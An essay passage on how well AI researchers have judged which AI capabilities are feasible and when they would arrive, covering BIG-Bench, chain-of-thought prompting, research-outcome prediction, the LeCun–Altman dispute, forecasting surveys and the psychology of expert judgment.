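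AI systems have advanced a lot since that survey. According to Chan and colleagues, they wrote over 80% of Anthropic's approved code by May 2026. The share of Anthropic's research and development that AI systems completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March to 26% in August. They also produced better solutions than human experts to one problem in AI safety research. But OpenAI's GPT-6 still failed some debugging tasks that experienced researchers can finish in hours or days. Sceptics and optimists can both keep their answers to AAAI's question, since the failures support one side and the trend supports the other.

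Researchers may have become less sceptical. About half of those in the Cybernews poll of October 2026 thought AGI needs a fundamental breakthrough, compared with the 76% who had doubted scaling. The poll was small and asked a different question, so it's weak evidence of a change.

### Tasks that were supposed to be too hard

Researchers also commit to a view of what AI can do when they write tests for it. In 2022, 450 authors from 132 institutions published BIG-Bench, a collection of 204 tasks ranging from physics problems to movie recommendations. *Confidence in the Reasoning of Large Language Models* (2024) describes them as tasks that people believed to be beyond language models. The best models averaged less than 20 on a scale where 0 means poor performance and 100 means very good performance.

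Later that year another group picked out the hardest tasks and called the set BIG-Bench Hard. *Invalid Logic, Equivalent Gains* (Schaeffer, Pistunova and colleagues, 2023) reports that the group removed tasks that had too few examples, lacked a human score for comparison or were awkward to mark. The group also removed every task on which the best model had already beaten the average human rater, which left 23 tasks.

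Existing models succeeded at some of those 23 almost at once. The people who compiled the set found that scores rose when they put three worked examples, with step-by-step reasoning, before each question. This technique, chain-of-thought prompting, changes only the text a model receives, so nobody had to train a new model or buy more compute. The models could already do better than the usual prompts had shown.

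Researchers also misunderstood why the technique worked. Schaeffer and colleagues rewrote the worked examples so that the reasoning was nonsense but the final answers were still correct. In one, the reasoning became that if tomorrow is 12 November 2019, then today is 12 November 2018. They tested the rewritten examples on Codex, an OpenAI model trained heavily on computer code. On average across the 23 tasks, the nonsensical examples worked nearly as well as the logical ones, and both beat asking for the answer directly. They also found unnoticed logical errors in at least three of the original hand-written prompts. They tested only one model, so the result may not hold for others, but it undermines the natural explanation that the examples teach a model to reason.

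GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, matched or beat humans on 17 of the 23 tasks, according to *Confidence in the Reasoning of Large Language Models*. By February 2025 the best models scored over 90% on the set, and developers had stopped reporting results on it.

Some of that success came from flaws in the tasks. Kazemi, Fatemi and colleagues (2025), in *BIG-Bench Extra Hard*, point out that 8 of the 23 tasks had only two possible answers, so a model could get about half the questions in those tasks right by guessing. In a task that asked models to recognise shapes from drawing instructions, a model could answer "triangle" whenever the instructions contained three straight lines. Most problems were short and took only a few steps of reasoning. A researcher who said in 2022 that models couldn't recognise shapes may have been right, even though models later passed the test.

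Kazemi and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, then replaced all 23 tasks with harder ones. Their experience suggests how badly researchers can judge difficulty in advance. One old task asked whether a logical expression such as "(not True) or False" is true. The team expected much longer expressions to be harder, but they weren't, because the model turned each one into a line of Python code and evaluated it. The team had to test each new version of the tasks on two reference models, and kept changing the tasks until both models scored below 70%.

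On the finished test, the best general-purpose model scored 9.8% and the best model specialised in reasoning scored 44.8%. Both figures are harmonic means, a kind of average that a few very low scores pull down sharply. *SUPERNOVA* (2026) puts strong reasoning models at about 50%, but its examples include OpenAI's o3, a 2025 model, so the figure is weak evidence about the newest systems.

The same thing has happened to most tests of reasoning. *The Ouroboros of Benchmarking* (2025) counts a benchmark as passed once any model scores 80%. Models had passed 27 of 52 benchmarks, including nearly all those released before 2025. The paper cautions that gains are often specific to one benchmark and needn't reflect the broader skill the benchmark is supposed to measure.

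Not all of these are failed feasibility judgments. People who write a hard test usually claim only that today's models can't pass it, and they want later models to pass. BIG-Bench did not claim that known methods could never do its tasks. The chain-of-thought episode is stronger evidence of poor judgment, because researchers underestimated models they could already test. Their opinions about a model a hundred times larger therefore deserve some doubt.

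### Guessing which research idea will work

The claim that researchers judge feasibility well assumes that experience teaches them which methods work. Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*. They took pairs of competing ideas from published papers, such as two ways of tricking a chatbot into breaking its rules, and wrote a summary of each that left out the results. The task was to pick the idea that had scored better on most of the paper's benchmarks.

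Wen and colleagues recruited 25 NLP researchers, five for each of five topics, including reasoning and AI agents. Most had published on their assigned topic. Each judged 6 to 12 pairs, spending about nine minutes per pair, and the majority vote of the five counted as the experts' answer. Wen and colleagues compared the experts' answers with those of a version of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 that they had trained on the outcomes of 6,000 older pairs and connected to a search engine for papers.

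| Who guessed | Pairs | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Experts, majority vote | 45 | 48.9% |
| Best expert on each topic | 45 | 60.0% |
| Trained system | 45 | 64.4% |
| Trained system, whole test set | 1,585 | 77% |
| Trained system, unpublished ideas | 33 | 63.6% |

The experts' vote was right on 22 of 45 pairs, about as many as coin tossing would give. With so few pairs, their true accuracy might be anywhere from the mid-thirties to the low sixties in percent. The pairs also seem to have been unusually hard, since the trained system did much worse on them than on the whole test set.

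The 60% for the best experts doesn't show hidden skill, because Wen and colleagues chose the best person on each topic using the same answers that they then scored. If five people tossed coins for nine pairs, the luckiest would get about 69% right on average. The 75% rate at which individual experts agreed with their group's majority, which Wen and colleagues compare to agreement between reviewers at a leading conference, doesn't show skill either. Each vote is part of the majority it is compared with, so five coin tossers would agree with their own majority 69% of the time.

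Wen and colleagues report that ideas with complicated but unhelpful mathematics often misled the experts, a plausible weakness in people whose training rewards sophistication. The trained system was less prone to this error.

The trained system did find useful information in the summaries. It can't simply have remembered the results, since at least one idea in each test pair was published after the model's training data ended, and the 33 unpublished pairs had never appeared online. Untrained models, including o3, did no better than chance. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) has since found that small models trained on leaderboard results can match or beat much larger untrained ones at a similar task, though only for NLP. Chan and colleagues add that AI systems sometimes also beat experts at predicting which next steps in a project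 are worth taking.

This is the best direct test of researchers' technical judgment, but it measures something narrower than the ability to judge feasibility. Both ideas in a pair usually work to some extent, and the question is which works better. Someone can be bad at answering that and still know that neither idea will produce a robot surgeon. Researchers also normally run small experiments before judging an idea, instead of judging it from a summary in nine minutes, and the scaling laws show how informative small experiments can be. The test does cast doubt on the confident opinion that a researcher gives about an untried method without running anything.

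### Two public claims and how they fared

In January 2020 a team at OpenAI published scaling laws for the prediction error of language models and concluded that larger models would continue to perform better. In May the company described GPT-3, a model with 175 billion parameters that could often do a new task after seeing a few examples of it in the prompt.

The claim about prediction error has held up well, although one detail was wrong. In 2022 researchers at DeepMind, Google's AI lab, showed that developers had been building models too large for the amount of text they trained them on. Their finding changed the recommended way to use a given amount of compute, but error still fell as compute grew.

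It is harder to say whether scaling also produced the abilities that people now associate with it. The researchers who built GPT-3 warned in the same paper that scaling up pure prediction would probably hit limits. They suggested adding methods such as learning from human preferences, reinforcement learning and training on images, all of which developers later used. Chan and colleagues attribute recent progress in mathematics and coding to models that generate their own attempts and learn from whether those attempts succeed, which is reinforcement learning. This method explains much of the difference between general-purpose and reasoning models on BIG-Bench Extra Hard.

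The GPT-3 team therefore deserve credit for both parts of their judgment. People who took it to mean that scale is all anyone needs don't deserve the same credit, because labs changed their methods while increasing compute, so nobody tested that claim by itself.

The newer methods also seem to need scale. Wen and colleagues trained an older model, GPT-3.5, on the same 6,000 pairs of ideas, and its accuracy rose from 45% to 53.7%, while GPT-4.1's rose from 51.9% to 77%. They suspect that GPT-4.1 benefited from both stronger reasoning and more recent knowledge. If so, a researcher in 2020 could have tried reinforcement learning on the models available and reasonably concluded that it didn't do much.

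In January 2022, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, said on Lex Fridman's podcast that a model trained only on text would never learn that pushing a table also moves the objects on it. He believed that no text explains this, so even a model as powerful as a "GPT-5000" wouldn't learn it.

About a year later, people gave LeCun's example to GPT-3.5, and it answered correctly. Wen and colleagues give September 2021 as the end of GPT-3.5's training data, four months before the interview, so the model is unlikely to have picked up the answer from people discussing it. OpenAI had trained the model on human ratings of its answers, but ratings teach a model which answers people prefer and would have taught it little about tables. The success came from the method LeCun's claim was about, so his error was about feasibility rather than timing.

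LeCun's broader point was that text leaves out most of what people know about the physical world, and one wrong example doesn't refute that. AAAI's 2025 report likewise argues, in its chapter on AI with a physical body, that an agent that only reads text or watches video can't learn how to act for itself, because text omits the everyday knowledge that writers assume their readers share. A model that can describe what happens to a cup on a moving table may still be unable to carry the cup. Critics could show that LeCun's example was wrong because anyone could check it, and vaguer sceptics have avoided the same embarrassment.

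The same chapter also contains a positive judgment, that there seem to be no intrinsic obstacles to embodied agents with human-level abilities. This may well be true, but it can't be refuted, because a robot that fails in 2040 would show only that engineers hadn't succeeded yet.

### Does OpenAI know how to build AGI?

In January 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote on his blog that the company was confident it knew how to build AGI as it had traditionally understood the term. In September 2026 Yann LeCun called language models "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence (Alliancy, *For Yann Le Cun, LLMs will not lead to human intelligence*, September 2026).

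Both men have an interest in the positions they take. Fortune (2025) notes that predictions of imminent AGI help to justify the hundreds of billions of dollars going into chips and energy, and OpenAI needs much of that money. LeCun left Meta in late 2025 to start a company working on a rival approach. These interests don't explain the whole disagreement, though. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report for the research organisation RAND, observe that people with similar training who work in the same organisations and look at the same data often reach very different conclusions.

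The two claims may not contradict each other. Altman didn't list the methods OpenAI would use, and by January 2025 the company was already training models with reinforcement learning on reasoning problems, so "how to build AGI" presumably meant more than making language models bigger. In early 2025, according to Fortune, LeCun objected to "just scaling up" language models. If OpenAI builds AGI from a language model, a great deal of reinforcement learning and some component nobody has invented yet, Altman can say that his company did it, and LeCun can say that language models weren't enough.

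To settle the dispute, they would have to agree beforehand on what counts as a language model and which added methods are allowed. They would also have to agree on an amount of compute, since a claim that a capability will appear with "enough" compute rules out almost nothing. By Epoch AI's estimate, effective compute has been growing about 10.7x a year, so it would grow more than a hundredfold in two years. If developers tried hard with the agreed methods over that period and the capability barely improved, that would be fair evidence against Altman's claim.

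The capabilities most worth watching are those that are hardest to reach with today's training methods. Reinforcement learning works best where a computer can check an attempt quickly, as it can with a proof or a program. Chan and colleagues consider it an open question how widely the approach generalises, and mention biology as a field where feedback may be slower, noisier and more expensive. An AI system that planned a year of laboratory work as well as a good biologist, and chose the right experiments, would be strong evidence that current methods extend beyond problems a computer can check quickly.

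Research in machine learning offers a nearer test. An automated system has already written a paper that reviewers accepted for a workshop at a leading conference. According to Wen and colleagues, people chose three of 256 candidate papers by hand, and one of the three was accepted. The system still lacks the ability to tell which ideas are worth pursuing, as did the 25 experts. It would be a real advance if a system repeatedly chose its own three papers and had them accepted at a main conference. That would support Altman's position more than it would weaken LeCun's, because LeCun could reply that papers are made of text.

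Physical skill would be harder for LeCun to explain away. If a language model could tidy an unfamiliar kitchen after further training on video and a modest amount of robot practice, that would be strong evidence against his claim that such models can't learn how the world works. If robots became competent only after engineers replaced the language model with a system that learns to predict physical events, he would have been right about the method, even if AGI arrived when Altman predicted.

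## How good have AI researchers been at judging when?

Few dated forecasts by AI researchers are old and precise enough to check. The most useful come from AI Impacts' 2016 survey, in which researchers who had published at two leading machine learning conferences estimated when AI would be able to do 32 narrow tasks, such as folding laundry, writing good Python code and winning at poker. Levermore (2023), of the research organisation Rethink Priorities, compared their median answers with publicly known AI capabilities as of February 2023, about six and a half years after the survey.

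### Scoring the 2016 forecasts

Levermore used the answers in which respondents gave the years when a task's chance of being feasible would reach 10%, 50% and 90%. Because the survey's definition of "feasible" gives a lab a year to do the task, he took the chances for early 2022 and allowed another year for somebody to do it. By his count, respondents expected about 9 of the 32 tasks to be feasible by early 2022, and 10 were. He first put their Brier score at 0.19, then revised it to 0.21 after changing his verdict on two tasks.

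Levermore then checked whether other dates would have scored better. If every date had been 1.5 times further away, the score would have been 0.26 or 0.27 (his post gives both figures), and if every date had been 1.5 times nearer, it would have been 0.29. Moving the dates by a factor of 1.2 in either direction also made the score worse. On average, the respondents judged the speed of progress about right.

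They were less good at judging which tasks would come first. Someone who also expected nine successes but gave all 32 tasks the same 28% chance would have scored 0.22, practically the same as the researchers. Four of the eight tasks that respondents gave at least even odds happened, as did six of the other 24. Levermore rounded each chance down to the nearest of the three levels, which seems to count against the researchers, but interpolating between the levels gives no better score. He saw more skill in the forecasts because randomly reassigning them among the tasks worsened the score to 0.31. But he did this only once, and the average over all possible reassignments is about 0.27.

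The four tasks that AI didn't achieve, though respondents thought it probably would, were winning at StarCraft, winning at Angry Birds, winning Atari games after 20 minutes of training, and folding laundry. The six it achieved unexpectedly included writing Python code, transcribing speech and answering open-ended questions. AI improved faster than respondents expected at language and software, and more slowly at games and robotics. AlphaGo had beaten a Go champion a few months before the survey, which may have made games look like the easiest area for AI.

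Respondents had forecast when a leading lab *could* do each task, but Levermore could check only whether somebody had publicly done it, and all these scores depend on that substitution. A lab might have beaten Angry Birds within a year if it had tried, for example. So his count of ten is probably too low, and he thought the true number could be anywhere from 7 to 15. If it was 15, the researchers had greatly underestimated progress.

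One of Levermore's verdicts shows how much this matters. In February 2023, he judged that AI could not yet write a history essay that would earn high marks at high school. OpenAI released GPT-4 the next month, and he thought that it could. GPT-4 had already existed for months by then. In a comment on Steinhardt's *AI forecasting two years in* (2023), a forecaster says that he stayed out of a question in a 2022 tournament because he had known GPT-4's result many months before the public did. Counting the essay as feasible would raise the researchers' Brier score to 0.24, hardly better than answering 50% to everything.

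By August 2026, the date at which respondents gave even odds had passed for 28 of the 32 tasks, up from eight when Levermore scored them, so a new scoring would be much more informative than his.

### Mathematics

The 2016 list included two mathematical tasks. Respondents gave AI an even chance of winning the Putnam competition, a contest for North American undergraduates, by 2051, and of producing and proving theorems fit for the top journals by 2066. Respondents to the 2023 survey expected publishable theorems in 2045.

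In July 2025, AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school students. The Putnam is a different contest, but it also asks for full solutions to hard new problems, so the 2051 forecast for it now looks about 25 years too late.

It is harder to say when AI will meet the journal milestone, or whether it already has. Olympiad problems come with known solutions and a marking scheme. A theorem has to be correct, new and interesting enough for a top journal, and referees can take months or years to decide. AI companies have begun to announce proofs of new results, but an announcement doesn't show that a proof meets this standard, and it may not make clear how much people helped. The 2045 date could be about twenty years too late, but this can't be confirmed until mathematicians have checked such proofs and accepted them as work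 of that standard.

### A date that stood still and then jumped

The researchers' date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) moved one year earlier between the 2016 and 2022 surveys, from 2061 to 2060, and then 13 years earlier in the next 14 months, to 2047.

Researchers had good reason to change their forecasts in 2023, when there was plenty of news, including GPT-4. It is stranger that the average date hardly moved over the previous six years, when OpenAI published its scaling laws and GPT-3. Many researchers seem to have changed their minds only after ChatGPT became available to everyone. The forecasts of 2060 and 2047 are 13 years apart, so at least one will be wrong by more than six years, whenever HLMI arrives.

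However, both dates are midpoints of very wide forecasts. The 2022 respondents gave a 10% chance of HLMI by 2029, and the 2023 respondents gave the same chance by 2027, only two years earlier. Arrival in 2030 would therefore be surprising under the 2022 forecast but would not refute it.

Luke Muehlhauser reviewed earlier AI forecasts for Open Philanthropy in 2016 and noticed that the median predicted date seemed to recede by about one year per year, always staying 10 to 50 years ahead. He suspected that people who have no idea when a technology will arrive choose a date in that range because an earlier date needs a clear path and a later one sounds overconfident. Surveys since then no longer fit this pattern, as the predicted wait for HLMI fell from 45 years in 2016 to 38 in 2022, 24 in 2023 and 18 in 2024.

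### Benchmark scores: mostly too slow

Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher at Berkeley, began a more precise test in 2021. He paid forecasters on the platform Hypermind to predict the best score any AI system would get on several benchmarks each June until 2025. Two of the benchmarks were MATH, which consists of problems from mathematics contests, and MMLU, which consists of multiple-choice exams from high school to postgraduate level. The forecasters predicted a best score of 12.7% on MATH for June 2022, but the actual score was 50.3%.

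Steinhardt thought that AI experts, himself included, had underestimated progress even more than the forecasters had. He then published his own forecasts for June 2023 and did much better. The MATH result fell at the 41st percentile of his forecast, slightly below his median, and the MMLU result fell at the 66th, slightly above it. The crowd on the forecasting site Metaculus did about as well. Hypermind's forecasters were again far off on MMLU.

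Steinhardt attributes the improvement partly to effort. In the first year, his impression of the experts came from hallway conversations, while in the second, experts wrote down probabilities and could win a little money. People who volunteer a forecast may also know more than the people he happened to talk to. He scored his own forecasts on only two questions, so his good result is weak evidence about researchers in general.

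In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, AI experts and superforecasters answered the same questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports the results for the first 38 questions to be resolved, four of which measured AI progress directly.

| Outcome | Chance given by experts | Chance given by superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
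| Score reached on MMLU | 25.0% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Superforecasters and experts both expected slower progress than AI made, but the experts were less wrong on every question. On the MATH benchmark, superforecasters at first gave only a 5% chance that the best score in 2024 would be above 55%, because many of them had missed a Google model called Minerva that had just raised the record from 7% to 50%. Steinhardt points out that the experts may have done better simply because they heard about Minerva in time.

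The advantage disappears across all 38 questions, on which superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own fields were almost equally accurate, with no statistically significant difference. On climate technology, the experts' forecasts were further off than the superforecasters'. Experts expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Experts expected machines to capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, and superforecasters expected 0.32 million, but the total was 0.01 million.

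In both fields, the experts expected faster change than the superforecasters did. This made them more accurate about AI, where change was fast, and less accurate about climate technology, where it was slow. Their better results on AI may reflect specialists' general optimism about the technology they work on, as well as their knowledge. Four questions about AI and two about climate technology are too few to show how much each contributed.

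Experts have continued to underestimate AI progress on benchmarks. In November and December 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel, whose experts are not all AI researchers, to predict the best score in 2026 on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that the median expert predicted 14% for 2026 and 33% for the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed.

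The miss is large but is based on very few problems. A commenter on the institute's post points out that the hard set contained 15, of which GPT-5.2 solved five. Four earlier models had solved one each, three different problems in all, so GPT-5.2 added only two to those that some AI could solve. An expert who predicted 14% expected about two correct answers.

The same panel's forecasts for time horizons were also soon out of date. In spring 2026, experts, superforecasters and the public all expected the 80% time horizon to grow from 1.5 hours to between 3 and 3.5 by the end of the year. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos to its chart, with a horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes. The Forecasting Research Institute notes that this was already close to the December forecasts, with more than seven months left in the year.

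### Forecasts for 2025

At the end of 2024 and the beginning of 2025, AI Digest asked people to predict how AI would develop during 2025. The 421 respondents were mostly readers of its newsletter and followers of its posts on X. Epoch AI reports that 73% said they had professional or academic experience in AI, but most of these had five years or less. Half of the respondents expected HLMI by 2030, many years earlier than the published researchers in AI Impacts' surveys did.

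| Question | Value when the survey opened | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench: machine learning engineering (1 = human expert) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified: fixing real software | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench: cybersecurity contests | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld: using a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath: very hard mathematics | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
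| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming computers or technology as the country's top problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

Epoch AI's conclusion that the forecasters were mostly right about benchmarks is a little generous. They expected gains of 27 percentage points on Cybench and about 36 on OSWorld, but the actual gains were 47 and 48. Their median forecast for FrontierMath was nearly perfect, but it combined errors in opposite directions. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored about 25% on FrontierMath. People who answered before the announcement were about 30% too low, and those who answered afterwards were about 10% too high.

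Respondents were better at judging their own uncertainty than at giving accurate medians. Some also gave a range that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the result. On average across the five benchmarks, 81% of these ranges contained the result, but for revenue only 58% did. Everyone was forecasting the same five benchmark results, so a single surprise such as o3 could have changed the 81% figure a lot.

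Respondents' worst forecast was for revenue, the question that depends most on customers and least on machine learning. Part of the error came from the survey's outdated starting point of $4.7 billion, which included OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. The true total at the end of that year was about $6.4 billion. Many respondents also seem to have assumed that revenue would double or triple each year. Even tripling the correct figure would have given only $19.2 billion, because revenue grew by a factor of 4.8.

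The respondents also gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its own rating of its models' biological and chemical dangers from "medium" to "high", which it did. Some had argued that OpenAI would have reasons to avoid reporting such a rise.

In *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, the AI Futures Project tentatively concludes that the world is "naively" on track for HLMI around 2030, because the median respondent expected it then and the respondents had been about right on benchmarks. But the project also reports that people who expected HLMI after 2030 forecast the year about as well as people who expected it earlier. Epoch AI found that the group expecting it later did slightly better, though the difference could easily be chance. Good benchmark forecasts are therefore no evidence for the early date. Two people can agree on next year's benchmark score but disagree about what an AI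 with that score could do for an employer, and so expect HLMI decades apart.

In the 2022 tournament, short-term accuracy similarly gave no help in choosing between long-term beliefs. Participants who had been more accurate on the first 38 questions did not differ from the less accurate ones in their views about long-term risks to humanity. Those views were about danger rather than dates, but they also concerned the distant future.

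### Dates that came too early

AI's founders made the opposite mistake, expecting capabilities too soon. Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, who wrote some of the first AI programs, predicted in 1958 that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. They were right that a computer could do it, but it took almost four times as long, until IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997. In 1965 Simon wrote that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do.

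Famous predictions like these are a poor sample of what researchers thought. Muehlhauser went back to the original texts and found that optimism did peak between 1956 and 1973, but that later writers often exaggerate it. In 1973 the researcher Donald Michie surveyed British and American computer scientists working in or near AI. Almost all thought human-level computing was more than twenty years away, and they were right. After that, few experts expected it in the medium term. In the best-known collection of individual predictions, about 70% come from three groups: the earliest AI scientists, a close circle of futurists from the 1990s, and people one blogger interviewed in 2011 and 2012.

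A well-known 2012 review by Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala found that the dates given by AI experts were indistinguishable from those given by everybody else, but AI Impacts later traced this result to a spreadsheet error, and Armstrong and Sotala agreed. Even when corrected, the review doesn't show whether experts judge timing better than outsiders.

Self-driving cars are the best recent example of predicted dates that were too early. The roboticist Rodney Brooks (2026), in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, describes how the goal changed. People first imagined a private car that could take its owner anywhere without a driver, but today the term mostly means taxi services in particular cities. General Motors closed its service, Cruise, in December 2024, about a year after suspending it. Cruise had not been fully open about safety problems, including an accident in which one of its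 cars dragged an injured person along the street.

On 1 January 2018, Brooks made his own dated predictions about self-driving cars, AI and space travel, and he has scored them every January since. Many readers thought them very pessimistic at the time. Eight years later, he finds that he was, overall, "a little too optimistic".

Brooks attributes many bad forecasts to confusing the speeds at which researchers have new ideas, excitement builds, companies deploy a technology at scale, and the technology changes the economy. A demonstration shows only that a system can work at least once. Brooks also has a separate category for things that seem to have arrived but depend on people the company hasn't mentioned.

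Brooks cites an example from December 2025, when a power cut turned off traffic lights across San Francisco. Cars from Waymo, the leading American robotaxi service, stopped at junctions and blocked them. Waymo said its cars can treat a dark signal as a stop sign, but sometimes ask a human to confirm the decision. They had met more than 7,000 dark signals that day, and the requests piled up. Brooks thinks how often people have to intervene will decide whether such services make money. Someone who counts any paid ride without a driver in the car as self-driving would date its arrival earlier than he does.

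In 2018, Brooks correctly predicted when AI's next big success would come without knowing what the technology would be. He said it would arrive no earlier than 2023 and that the paper behind it had already been published. Language models became that success in 2023, using a design that Google researchers had published in June 2017. Brooks admits that he was lucky with the year. He was relying on 42 years of watching how long ideas in AI take to spread, rather than on knowledge of the field's methods.

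### Researchers against a trend line

Forecasters can also extrapolate from past results instead of relying on expert opinion. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* mentions a long-running study in which political experts predicted events less accurately than crude extrapolation did. It adds that progress in many technologies, including computer hardware and solar energy, has been remarkably regular, so AI experts might forecast well by using the same regularity. Muehlhauser cites Mullins (2012), a large review of old technology forecasts, which suggests that extrapolating from numbers usually beats expert judgment.

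The 2022 tournament compared individual forecasters with two simple rules, one assuming no change and the other assuming that the current trend would continue. Individual experts and superforecasters failed to beat either rule, though both groups easily beat members of the public. The median forecast of the whole group was much more accurate than a typical individual's, but there is only weak evidence that it beat the no-change rule and none that it beat the trend rule. The rules did well partly because many questions concerned rare events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. The no-change rule would presumably have done badly on the AI benchmarks.

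Forecasters who extrapolate still have to choose which trend to extend. The experts' forecast for time horizons, 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, implies a doubling about every seven months, which is METR's original long-run trend. Extending the more recent trend, a doubling about every four months, would have given 6.4 hours. The experts may have extrapolated carefully but chosen the slower trend.

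In January 2017, Miles Brundage, who studied AI policy and progress, published about a dozen predictions for the year, with a probability for each. In *Review of my 2017 Forecasts* (2018), he scored them at 0.22, but his calculation includes a conditional prediction that he says he left out. Without it, the score is 0.21. All his errors were too optimistic. Two of the worst, about speech recognition and the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, came from deferring to a few optimistic specialists. The predictions he made by extending a graph did better.

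One of Brundage's forecasts was that, by the end of 2017, the best AI system's median score across several dozen Atari games would be between 300% and 500% of a professional games tester's. He got the range by extending two lines by eye. A system called Ape-X reached 434%, but it used much more computing power than earlier systems. The best score with resources comparable to theirs was 223%, which is below Brundage's range. Marc Bellemare, a specialist in Atari-playing AI who helped Brundage check the results, said such comparisons measure "the availability of resources to AI researchers" more than progress in the technology. The forecast came true because researchers had more computing power as well as better methods, and Brundage hadn't needed to predict how much computing power they would have.

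## Why might research expertise help with one judgment and not the other?

Psychologists disagreed for decades about whether experts have good judgment. Some studied chess masters and fire commanders, who often make excellent decisions within seconds. Others studied clinical psychologists and found that simple formulas predicted patients' behaviour better. Shanteau (1992), in *Competence in experts*, argued that both sides were right but had studied different kinds of task. He theorised that competence depends on knowledge, certain personality traits, skill in making hard decisions, good strategies and a suitable task, and argued that earlier researchers had paid too little attention to the task.

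If he is right, the same person can be good at judging whether a method will work but bad at judging when a company will use it.

### Tasks that people can learn

Shanteau reviewed evidence on about twenty occupations. Livestock judges, astronomers, test pilots and accountants performed well, while stockbrokers, court judges and intelligence analysts performed poorly. Experts tended to do well when outcomes were predictable, when the thing they were judging didn't change, and when they had plenty of practice and good feedback.

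The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein reached a similar view in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), although Kahneman had spent much of his career documenting errors of judgment and Klein had spent much of his studying the skill of people such as firefighters. They agreed that intuition deserves trust only when there is a stable connection between clues a person can observe and what happens next, and the person has had long practice with quick, clear feedback. Nurses in intensive care units for newborns meet both conditions, and some can tell that a baby is developing a dangerous infection before blood tests show it. Stock traders don't meet the first, because if public information reliably showed which shares would rise, buyers would already have pushed up the price.

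Most experts are good at only part of their job, a pattern Kahneman and Klein call "fractionated expertise". Auditors may be good at checking what customers owe a company and much worse at noticing signs of fraud. Weather forecasters predict temperature better than hail. A financial analyst may be skilled at judging whether a company will succeed but have no skill at judging whether its shares are cheap. An AI researcher who understands a method and then has to forecast a date is in a similar position to the analyst, because share prices and capability dates both depend on how much other people will spend.

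A good reputation doesn't show which tasks a person is good at. In *Expertise in Decision Making*, Larrick and Feiler define expertise partly by superior, reproducible performance, and note that some researchers rely on credentials or reputation instead. AI Impacts chooses its survey respondents because they have published at leading conferences, where reviewers judge research and have no reason to consider whether its authors can predict dates.

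### Feedback on methods and on dates

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a training method keeps improving with scale. She trains three small models, each with ten times the compute of the one before. If the removable error falls from 1 to 0.89 to 0.79, the scaling curve predicts 0.71 for the next tenfold increase. She trains that model and knows within weeks whether the prediction was right. If she does this ten times a year, she will have checked a hundred predictions in a decade.

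Suppose a researcher predicts in the first year of her career that AI will be able to write a publishable paper in ten years. She has to wait a decade to find out whether she was right. A thirty-year career has room for only three ten-year periods that don't overlap, so she can learn from the results of about two such forecasts before making her last. Predicting twenty capabilities at once helps less than it seems to, because one investment boom could make all twenty arrive early.

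Many AI researchers haven't yet seen how even one of their own ten-year forecasts turned out. Respondents to the 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues had worked in their main area of AI for a median of five years.

The essay *Overconfident Pessimism* similarly compares technology forecasters with weather forecasters, who learn every week whether they were right, while technology forecasters may wait 5 to 30 years. It also says that practice at judging one's own uncertainty seems to reduce overconfidence whatever the subject. Researchers could therefore become more cautious in their predictions about 2040 by making and checking predictions about next month, though this would teach them nothing about chip supply.

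Research expertise may also help more with judging whether a capability can be built because the subject of that judgment is more stable. Shanteau observed that psychologists who admired experts had mostly studied fields such as physics, where the subject stays the same, while the critics had mostly studied human behaviour. How a network responds to training is more like physics. The date a capability arrives depends on investors and executives, who change their minds, sometimes because of a forecast. An investor who reads that a capability is two years away may pay for the chips that bring it forward.

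Researchers can't easily tell which of their own judgments to trust. According to Kahneman and Klein, people feel confident when the information they have fits together, even if it is flimsy, and they can't sense whether an intuition came from skill. A researcher who has often been right about methods may feel just as sure about when a capability will exist.

### Where the feedback runs out

Few AI researchers get quick feedback on what happens at scale, although the argument so far assumes that they do. Only a handful of companies can pay for the largest training runs, and most of the language researchers surveyed in 2022 worked in universities. A researcher whose largest experiment uses a ten-thousandth of a leading lab's compute learns quickly how a method behaves at that size. She has to extrapolate to larger sizes, and some methods that do little for small models work well on large ones.

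Quick feedback can also teach the wrong lesson. Kahneman and Klein borrow an example from the psychologist Robin Hogarth, who calls such situations "wicked". An early twentieth-century doctor believed he could tell which patients were about to develop typhoid by feeling their tongues. He didn't wash his hands between patients, so he gave them the disease he had predicted.

A lab director who thinks an approach won't scale may give it no chips. The approach then stays small and produces weak results, and the director concludes that he was right. This may have happened to neural networks after Minsky and Papert's proof, when fewer people were left to run the experiments that would have shown that the doubts were mistaken.

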